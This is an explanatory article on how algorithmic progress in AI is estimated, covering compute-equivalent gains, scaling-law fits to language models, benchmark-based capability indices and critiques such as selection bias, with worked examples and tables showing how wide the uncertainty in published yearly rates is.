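# Algorithmic progress in AI: how it is measured, how uncertain the estimates are, and what follows for forecasts and public projects

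## What algorithmic progress means and why it has to be inferred

Algorithmic progress is the part of the improvement in artificial intelligence that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Researchers usually express it as how much less computation it takes this year than last year to train a system to the same level of ability. Nobody observes this reduction directly, so researchers infer it from test scores, release dates and rough tallies of computation. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, published estimates for language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) range from about a 1.1-fold to about a 300-fold reduction a year.

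OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, is about an eighth the size of the company's 2020 model GPT-3 and took about the same amount of computation to train. Yet it scores far higher on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores between 80 and 85 percent, depending on how long the model reasons before answering. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, converts the difference between the two models into a rate of algorithmic progress, a two- to fivefold gain per year.

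The two models differ in score but not in computation, so comparing them doesn't directly show how much computation the newer methods save. Ho estimates the saving from how MMLU scores rose with computation among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, which indicates how much more computation a larger model built with the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Nobody trained that larger model. The range is also wider than the annual rates suggest, because over the five years and two months between the two releases, doubling every year compounds to a factor of about 36, and quintupling every year to more than 4,000.

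### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its parameters are adjusted to improve its predictions of the next token. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives a training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

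The training compute of gpt-oss-20b is less certain. OpenAI reports that a larger sister model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips and that gpt-oss-20b took "almost 10x fewer", or about 210,000 hours. Assuming each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, that comes to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as GPT-3. A different assumption about chip speed would change the result in proportion, so the two models' training compute is only estimated to be the same.

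Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns from a large amount of text. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model for tasks. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Post-training compute is harder to count. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute used to generate the attempts, score them against a reference copy of the model, and update the parameters. For years, leaving post-training compute out of estimates hardly mattered, because most developers spent about a hundred times more on pre-training, as Epoch AI notes. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since gpt-oss-20b is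 a reasoning model and GPT-3 is not, the comparison between them mixes gains from both stages.

The most basic measure of performance is loss, the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts text outside its training data. The penalty is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing blindly among 20 equally likely tokens. Performance can also be measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as MMLU. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but they can no longer separate a good model from a better one when both score near the top of the scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had already reached 93 percent on MMLU.

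A scaling law connects the two sides. It is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the constants come from the fit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) bases its estimate on this formula. Anyone can use it to calculate how much an old method would have to be scaled up to match a new one, without doing the training run, but the answer depends on the extrapolation being accurate.

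### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) names three inputs to progress in AI: compute, data and algorithms. Researchers express the benefit of an algorithmic innovation in terms of compute by estimating its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to achieve the same result without the innovation.

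Suppose the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³. The compute-equivalent gain is 4. A developer that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 4 × 10²⁴. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date, so the developer's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer triples its training compute the following year and finds no further innovations, its effective compute rises to 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

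Some authors state the rate as a yearly factor and others as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, it has halved after T months when g^(T/12) = 2, and so

T = 12 ln 2 / ln g

At 3 times a year the halving time is about 7.6 months, close to the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training.

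| Yearly factor g | Halving time T |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 87 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 3 | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months |
| 60 | 2.0 months |
| 300 | 1.5 months |

When progress is fast, large differences in the yearly rate correspond to small differences in halving time. Estimates of 60-fold and 300-fold gains a year differ by a factor of five, but their halving times differ by only about two weeks.

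### The rate as a residual

Economists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how much of a country's growth came from better technology. They have statistics on output, machinery and hours of work, but not on know-how. They therefore take the growth in output, subtract what the growth in machinery and labour can account for, and credit the rest, called the Solow residual, to productivity. Researchers usually estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in the same way, by taking the improvement in models and subtracting the part that extra compute explains.

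*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) does the subtraction explicitly, using working speed to measure performance. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some unaided and the rest with one of 13 language models. For each year later that a model was released, the logarithm of the time a task took was 0.083 lower, a drop in time of about 8 percent. Training compute had grown about sixfold a year, and Merali calculates from the effect of compute on speed that this growth accounts for 0.048 of the 0.083. Merali labels the remaining 0.035 algorithmic progress, "effectively the Solow residual of AI production".

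Merali reports that the experiment measures the effect of compute imprecisely (p ≈ 0.31, too weak to rule out no effect). If the effect were zero, algorithmic progress would account for the whole 0.083 improvement. If it were twice the central estimate, which the data also allow, compute would account for 0.096, more than the total, and the estimate of algorithmic progress would be negative. The regression behind the compute figure also does not hold release date constant. Newer models tend to use more compute, so the compute term probably includes some of the benefit of better methods.

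Errors in the other terms therefore carry over into the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, and they can be amplified. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and assumes that the score equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the methods. It estimates k, the return to compute, from families of models that share one training recipe. One family gives k = 0.20 and a rate of 4× per year, while another gives k = 0.12 and a rate of 20× per year. A lower k raises the rate in two ways. Compute explains less of the improvement, so more is attributed to better methods, and each point attributed to methods corresponds to a larger multiple of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues had no strong reason to discard either family.

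Uncounted compute can also look like algorithmic progress. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training suggests a gain of more than thirtyfold, although DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. If developers tune their models to a popular benchmark, scores rise without a matching rise in compute, and the difference is also counted as algorithmic progress.

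Researchers could avoid the subtraction by training one model with last year's recipe and this year's compute, and another with this year's recipe and last year's compute. They have done versions of this at small scale. It is hardly practical at the largest scale, because training is so expensive (Epoch AI estimates that pre-training GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million) and developers keep many of their recipes secret.

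### Earlier measurements

This subtraction predates language models. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 survey by Grace that estimated how much a doubling of hardware improves play at chess and Go, then attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Across several fields, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, but advised treating the figures as optimistic because people tend to measure problems where progress is fast.

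In some fields, researchers can test algorithmic progress directly. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. These programs are small enough to run on very old computers. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three new ones on 200 problems, allowing 15 minutes per problem, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

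| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (Grasp 1996, zChaff 2001, siege 2003) | 73, 48, 37 | 76, 71, 93 |
| New solvers (Glucose 2016, CaDiCal 2019, MapleSat 2019) | 106, 98, 77 | 188, 190, 195 |

New programs on the old machine did slightly better than old programs on the new machine, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. But the averages make the credit hard to divide. Old programs on the old machine solved about 53 problems. The new machine alone added 27, the new programs alone added 41, and both together added 138, so about half the improvement belongs to neither cause by itself. Part of this joint effect may come from the time limit, which turns a gradual speed-up into a yes-or-no result, but they also warn that the two causes are not fully separable, since programmers write for the hardware they have. Estimating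 algorithmic progress as a residual leaves no separate term for the joint effect, so it gets counted under either hardware or algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, applied the idea of a fixed target to neural networks. Their target was 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off widespread interest in the field. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. They trained later designs from scratch and counted the operations each one needed to reach the target. By 2019 the number of operations had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

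This evidence is about as reliable as any available, because the photographs stayed the same and researchers could count the operations. The result still depended on details of training. If AlexNet's creators had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, they would have lost almost no accuracy, but the same calculation would have given a 30-fold improvement. A minor change to the training schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

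### Training or running, catch-up or frontier, algorithms or data

Estimates that look comparable often measure different things. Hernandez and Brown measured training compute because they wanted to know which systems people could build, which is a separate question from how much a finished system costs to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that figure reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms. Training compute can even fall while the cost of use rises. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques allow developers to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, but the user then pays for longer answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b generates more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per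 problem.

Most of the rates also describe catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match what an earlier model could already do. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run yet to reach each capability level, and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 each year. Frontier progress is the gain in capability that better methods bring to the largest training runs. The two rates can differ. Distillation, for example, lets developers copy an existing ability with little compute, but someone has to train the stronger model first.

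The estimate can also depend on the direction of the comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 models may differ from the compute 2024 methods would save in reproducing 2020 models. The two agree if an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some innovations, called scale-dependent, save a larger proportion in larger training runs. The same essay notes that in image recognition, the halving time can vary by a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy.

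The word "algorithmic" is often too narrow for what researchers have measured. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. The data stayed fixed in the ImageNet study but changed between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained on trillions of tokens with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that statistics on published models cannot easily show how much algorithms and data each contributed, because developers change both at once and the analyst controls neither. When a study cannot separate the two, "software progress" is a more accurate name for what it measures.

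## Estimates from a statistical model of past language models

Later work on language models often refers to a rate that Ho and colleagues published in a March 2024 preprint. They collected test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that included a steady improvement with the calendar year. They measured algorithmic progress as the improvement associated with the year after accounting for model size and data. By that measure, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The rate covers only pre-training.

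### Why fit a whole curve

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition against a single target accuracy. This method is simpler, but its result depends on the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated the halving time for five different accuracy targets on ImageNet, with accuracy based only on the network's first guess. The last column converts their halving times into yearly factors.

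| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

An easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because an old design can reach it with a moderate amount of extra compute. An old design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or might never reach it, so almost all of the improvement counts as better methods. Nearly all of the roughly tenfold difference between the halving times in the table comes from the last row. The choice of target matters fairly little between 60 and 84 percent, but at 88 percent, close to the best scores of the time, the method gives an implausible rate.

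Ho and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with language models. They compared the training compute of three earlier models, GPT-2, Gopher and Megatron-LM, with that of later models that matched one of them. The compute needed halved every 5.9, 6.9 or 14.9 months, depending on which model was matched, which means it fell by a factor of between 1.7 and 4.1 a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to all the networks in their dataset, about a hundred according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*:

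Accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(number of training images)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so C and D act as two limits on accuracy, one from compute and one from data. Since the year and the logarithm of compute both appear in C, the fit can be used to compare their effects. The estimates of α_year and α_compute are almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of better methods has about the same effect on C as multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7. After refitting the formula to random resamplings of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu report that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range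 of 1.4 to 10.

Hernandez and Brown's 16 months falls inside this interval but is much longer than nine months. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the gap. Hernandez and Brown chose a low target, and they retrained old networks with modern software libraries, which may have made those networks look better than they originally were.

In their own table, however, the halving time near AlexNet's accuracy is still under eight months, so the low target explains little. Faster libraries also explain little, because they change how long the operations take, not how many are needed.

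The fitted formula also assumes that the rate of improvement was the same every year. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few networks to estimate a more flexible formula, and they warn readers not to conclude that progress was constant.

### From the scaling law to a rate

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language. They started with more than 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 that they tested themselves. They measured performance by perplexity on three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. They could use only the roughly 231 models whose publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size were also known. To stop any single paper from dominating the fit, they kept at most three models from each. They also excluded distilled models, which they expected to scale differently.

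The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities that grow with the year Y:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year. If β′ were 0.7, for example, a billion tokens one year after Y₀ would be worth as much as two billion tokens in Y₀. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

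L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The coefficients α_year and β_year measure how fast each part of the loss shrinks over time. Dividing them by the exponents turns them into savings, so that α′ = α_year/α and β′ = β_year/β. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, which means that the two growth rates add up, and the halving time in years is

T = ln 2 / (α′ + β′)

The published coefficients for parameters are 0.004 for α_year and 0.068 for α, so α′ is about 0.06. For data, β_year is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so β′ is 0.90. Together, α′ and β′ give a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report as the median across their resamplings.

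Taken literally, these numbers mean that a year of progress was equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much data but only about 6 percent more parameters. This split is unreliable because neither α_year nor β_year is statistically different from zero, and in the resamplings one tends to rise when the other falls, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. The model also can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of better use of the same text.

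The exponents are also so small that a small absolute error in one has a large effect on the estimated rate. For example, β is only 0.040. If it were 0.080 and β_year stayed the same, the estimated gain in data efficiency would be half as large.

### The estimate and its range

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the statistical model: 15 forms of the equation, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. They judged each version by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest, and predicting the loss of the one left out. Their preferred version lets A and B differ between the three texts but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It omits E, which they could not estimate well. It accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out losses.

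The comparison supports some improvement over time, because removing the year terms raises the average squared error on held-out models from about 0.049 to at least 0.063. Versions of the statistical model in which the scaling exponents also change over time predict about as well as the preferred version, and in them the changing exponents account for little of the progress.

The table gives the main results from the preprint and from the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, with yearly factors added. Intervals are 95 percent unless marked otherwise.

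| Version | Halving time in months | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Preprint, ten best versions | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| Conference, preferred model | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3, 90%) | 3.9 (2.1 to 12) |
| Conference, across versions | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0 (1.4 to 133) |

The central estimates are close together, between 2.7 and 3.9 times a year, but the upper ends of the ranges are much higher. A 256-fold gain every year for a decade would be absurd, and in the conference version Ho and colleagues express scepticism about the fastest rates.

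Several of their checks barely change the result. Allowing for correlation between models from the same paper gives a halving time of 8.1 months, and adjusting for each model's vocabulary size gives 8.0. The definition of training data matters more. The main analysis counts each token in the dataset once, even if the model read it several times. When Ho and colleagues counted every reading and dropped some 90 models for which they didn't know the number of passes, the halving time fell to 3.5 months, or about 11 times a year. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it was 9.1 months, or about 2.5 times a year. They describe these results as broadly consistent because the intervals overlap, but the central estimate depends heavily on how they treat the models with missing records.

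The form of the equation affects the estimate even more. A version that used only total compute, without separating parameters from data, gave halving times of one to five months. Ho and colleagues rejected it because it predicted held-out results very badly and implied that a model with a single parameter could do as well as a normal one if it were trained on enough text.

Perplexity scores from different years are also not perfectly comparable. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Algorithmic progress would take nearly four years to lower perplexity that much at the main estimate's rate of about 10 percent a year. Newer models can also use more of the preceding text, which makes the next token easier to predict. By a rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss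 from this was 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues think that such effects mostly add noise and are too small to overturn the estimate. That seems plausible for the finding that algorithms improved, but less so for the exact rate of improvement.

The data are too sparse to show whether progress sped up. Ho and colleagues compared the rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced acceleration only when they used 2017 as the cutoff, and they acknowledge that their method could easily miss smaller changes.

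They did separately estimate the effect of one innovation, the transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that became the standard for language models. Its estimated compute-equivalent gain is 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. A gain of 7.2 equals nearly two years of average progress.

### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues extrapolate that between 2014 and 2023, better pre-training methods improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They attribute a larger part of the improvement in those years to growth in compute.

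The 22,000-fold total covers 2014 to 2023, starting from the year of the earliest model in the dataset with a known training compute. The total is easy to attach to the wrong period, because the fit uses results from 2012 onwards and Hans Gundlach, the first author of a later experimental study, describes the paper as covering innovations from 2012 to 2023. The total works out at 3.0 times a year over the correct nine years, but would be only 2.5 times a year if spread over eleven.

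The total is also far less certain than the yearly rate. The preprint's preferred estimate, a halving time of 8.4 months, compounds to about 7,400-fold over nine years. The ends of its interval give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

No pair of models in Ho and colleagues' dataset shows a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one. This is unsurprising, since early researchers didn't train language models with enormous amounts of compute, but it means the extrapolation has not been checked directly.

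One reason to doubt the 22,000-fold total is that the statistical model doesn't account for innovations whose benefits depend on scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, which led developers to train smaller models on more data. Ho and colleagues calculate that this reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model. Older designs can also outperform the transformer at small scales. The total therefore doesn't mean that someone could use every modern method to match a large model with a tiny fraction of the compute, and Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that this is possible.

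### When better developers choose different budgets

The year terms also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this can distort the estimate in either direction. Developers know how good their algorithms are, for instance from small experiments, and may choose their compute budgets accordingly. An analyst who sees the budgets but not the quality of the algorithms will then confuse their effects.

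For example, suppose one of two developers always has methods twice as efficient as the other's. Each year, both double their efficiency and quadruple their compute. A model's score rises by one point whenever its effective compute doubles. The table shows what happens when the more efficient developer has the larger budget and when it has the smaller one.

| Developer and year | Efficiency | Compute (better developer spends more) | Score | Compute (better developer spends less) | Score |
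|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, year 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Better, year 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, year 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| Better, year 2 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

If the better developer spends more, a model with a compute budget of 4 scores 3 points in both years. The analyst concludes that methods haven't improved, because the fit attributes the effect of the better developer's algorithms to its compute.

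If the better developer spends less, a model with a budget of 4 scores 2 points in the first year and 4 in the second. Within each year, quadrupling compute appears to add only one point. The two-point improvement therefore looks equivalent to quadrupling compute twice, a 16-fold gain in one year, although the true gain is twofold in both cases.

Whitfill sees arguments for both patterns. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers and therefore the best algorithms. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to spend heavily on scale.

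To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, but with artificial losses generated as if data efficiency improved by 45 percent a year. The standard method estimated 16.5 percent a year when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers' algorithms differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

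Whitfill also offers tentative evidence that the published rate is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data, the exponent β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. Since the growth rate is β_year divided by β, it could be about nine times too high. The halving time would then be nine times longer, 76 months instead of 8.4, and progress would be about 1.1 times a year instead of 2.7.

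The ninefold figure has much less support than the general argument. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that most of their models lie in a middle range of training compute, where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes and are hard to tell apart. The experimental exponent also applies only to the loss above the floor E, whereas the preferred model omits E and describes the whole loss, which falls proportionally more slowly. Ho and colleagues tested a version with a floor and obtained similar exponents and a halving time of 8.8 months, but the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was approximately zero, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

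In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho accepted Whitfill's general point. Ho called the assumption of equal software quality across developers "clearly false" and described the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The same article mentions that Whitfill found an error in the study's code, which Ho said didn't change the numbers very much.

The article also gives the original estimate, recalculated with updated data, as a factor of 3 per year, with a wider 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64. The conference abstract by Ho and colleagues gives the same range as a halving time of 2 to 22 months but labels it a 90 percent interval. The interval covers uncertainty within the model but not selection bias. If the ninefold correction were right, the true rate would lie outside the interval.

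Ho still believes that compute requirements fall several-fold each year, partly because different approaches have produced similar rates. But Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to build, so that agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign the compute or the algorithm at random, or looking for events that changed developers' compute for reasons unrelated to their algorithms, such as a chip shortage that affected only some companies.

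## Estimates from benchmark scores and training compute

The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 leaves out post-training, where developers have since made some of their largest gains. A reasoning model can be far better at mathematics than an older model without being any better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. Newer studies therefore measure performance by benchmark scores instead of loss.

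Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the strongest reasoning models would all score close to full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to. To follow progress over several years, researchers have to combine many tests into one scale.

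### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues built such a scale with a method similar to one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. They assume that each model m has a single capability, C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

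The dataset contains 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark have a score. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. They then looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Release dates and training compute play no part in this step, so they did not assume the steady rise in capability that they found.

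The fit determines only relative positions. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The zero and unit therefore have to be chosen. The paper used WinoGrande to set them, which put the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI also maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks and discloses that Google DeepMind funded the original paper, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

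Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications* list. The original method found one best value for each capability and estimated error bars separately. The Bayesian version finds a range of plausible values, and Epoch AI reports their average with a 90 percent interval. It also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they define the scale, so every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

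A single number for each model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for about 71 percent of the variation on average among benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But it doesn't show which tasks a model is relatively good at. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

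### From capability to a yearly rate

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues use the relation described earlier between a model's capability and its training compute F:

C_m = k × log F_m + b_m

The return to compute, k, averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's openly released Llama models, each with four members. With k fixed, they can calculate b, the quality of the methods and data, for every model and see how it changed over time. Among models that set a new capability record, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by a factor g for which k × log g = 0.297. That gives

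g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6 times a year.

The paper gives a separate confidence interval for each model family instead of a single one for this figure: 2 to 10 for the first Llama, 1 to 10 for Llama 2, and 7 to 50 for Llama 3.1. Together they range from 1, which means no progress, to a 50-fold gain every year. Most of the disagreement comes from the return to compute, which was estimated from twelve models.

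Estimating k from every model with a known training compute uses more data but, like Merali's regression, attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute. This gives a k of 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7 times a year. Ho and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression that estimates the effects of compute and release date together. It gives a rate of about 20 times a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. Including the release date almost halves the estimated return to compute and raises the rate about sevenfold. Compute and release date rose together, so the regression can't easily separate their effects.

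The choice of models also affects the estimate. A company can set a capability record with mediocre methods and an enormous training run. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the main method gave an estimate of 9 times a year.

They also tried to observe the fall in compute directly. They took a narrow band of capability and found the first model in it, then each later one that used less compute than any before it. A line through those models gives a yearly rate. The median across ten bands was a factor of about 10 a year, but the individual rates ranged from 2 to 400. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 on the paper's scale gave 300, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which covers mostly the same capabilities, gave 10.

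When only three or four models determine a trend, a difference between companies can easily look like a change over time. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and OpenAI released it about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two companies had worked in parallel, and OpenAI had trained its model more efficiently. Treating that difference as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Whitfill's objection to the statistical models of text prediction applies here too, because both kinds of study have to assume that developers had similar methods at any given date.

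| Method | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 across the three families |
| Main method, most efficient models | 9 | 3 to 40 across the three families |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 (95%) |
| Ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
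| Direct observation, median | 10 | 2 to 400 across bands |

Ho and colleagues describe their results as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. That is true, but it is a weak test because the ranges are so wide that almost any rate between 2 and 40 times a year would have counted as consistent.

### MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress

Ho and colleagues used the direct method as a check in an appendix and considered it unreliable. Aaron Scher of MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, found it the most intuitive approach. Scher also pointed out that Ho and colleagues' main method depends on a handful of Llama models, which makes it odd to reject direct observation for lack of data.

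MIRI's analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks. Scher fixed a score, found each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Scher then repeated this for other scores. The median result was a 16-fold fall in required compute per year, or a halving every 2.9 months. The title's figure of 60 times a year is an average that Scher weighted by judgement. For the following year, Scher estimated a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

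The weighted average is much more sensitive to outliers than the median. Scher calculated a rate at scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on. The rate at 45 was almost 30,000 times a year, and that score received about an eighth of the total weight. Without it, the weighted average drops from 57 times a year to about 25.

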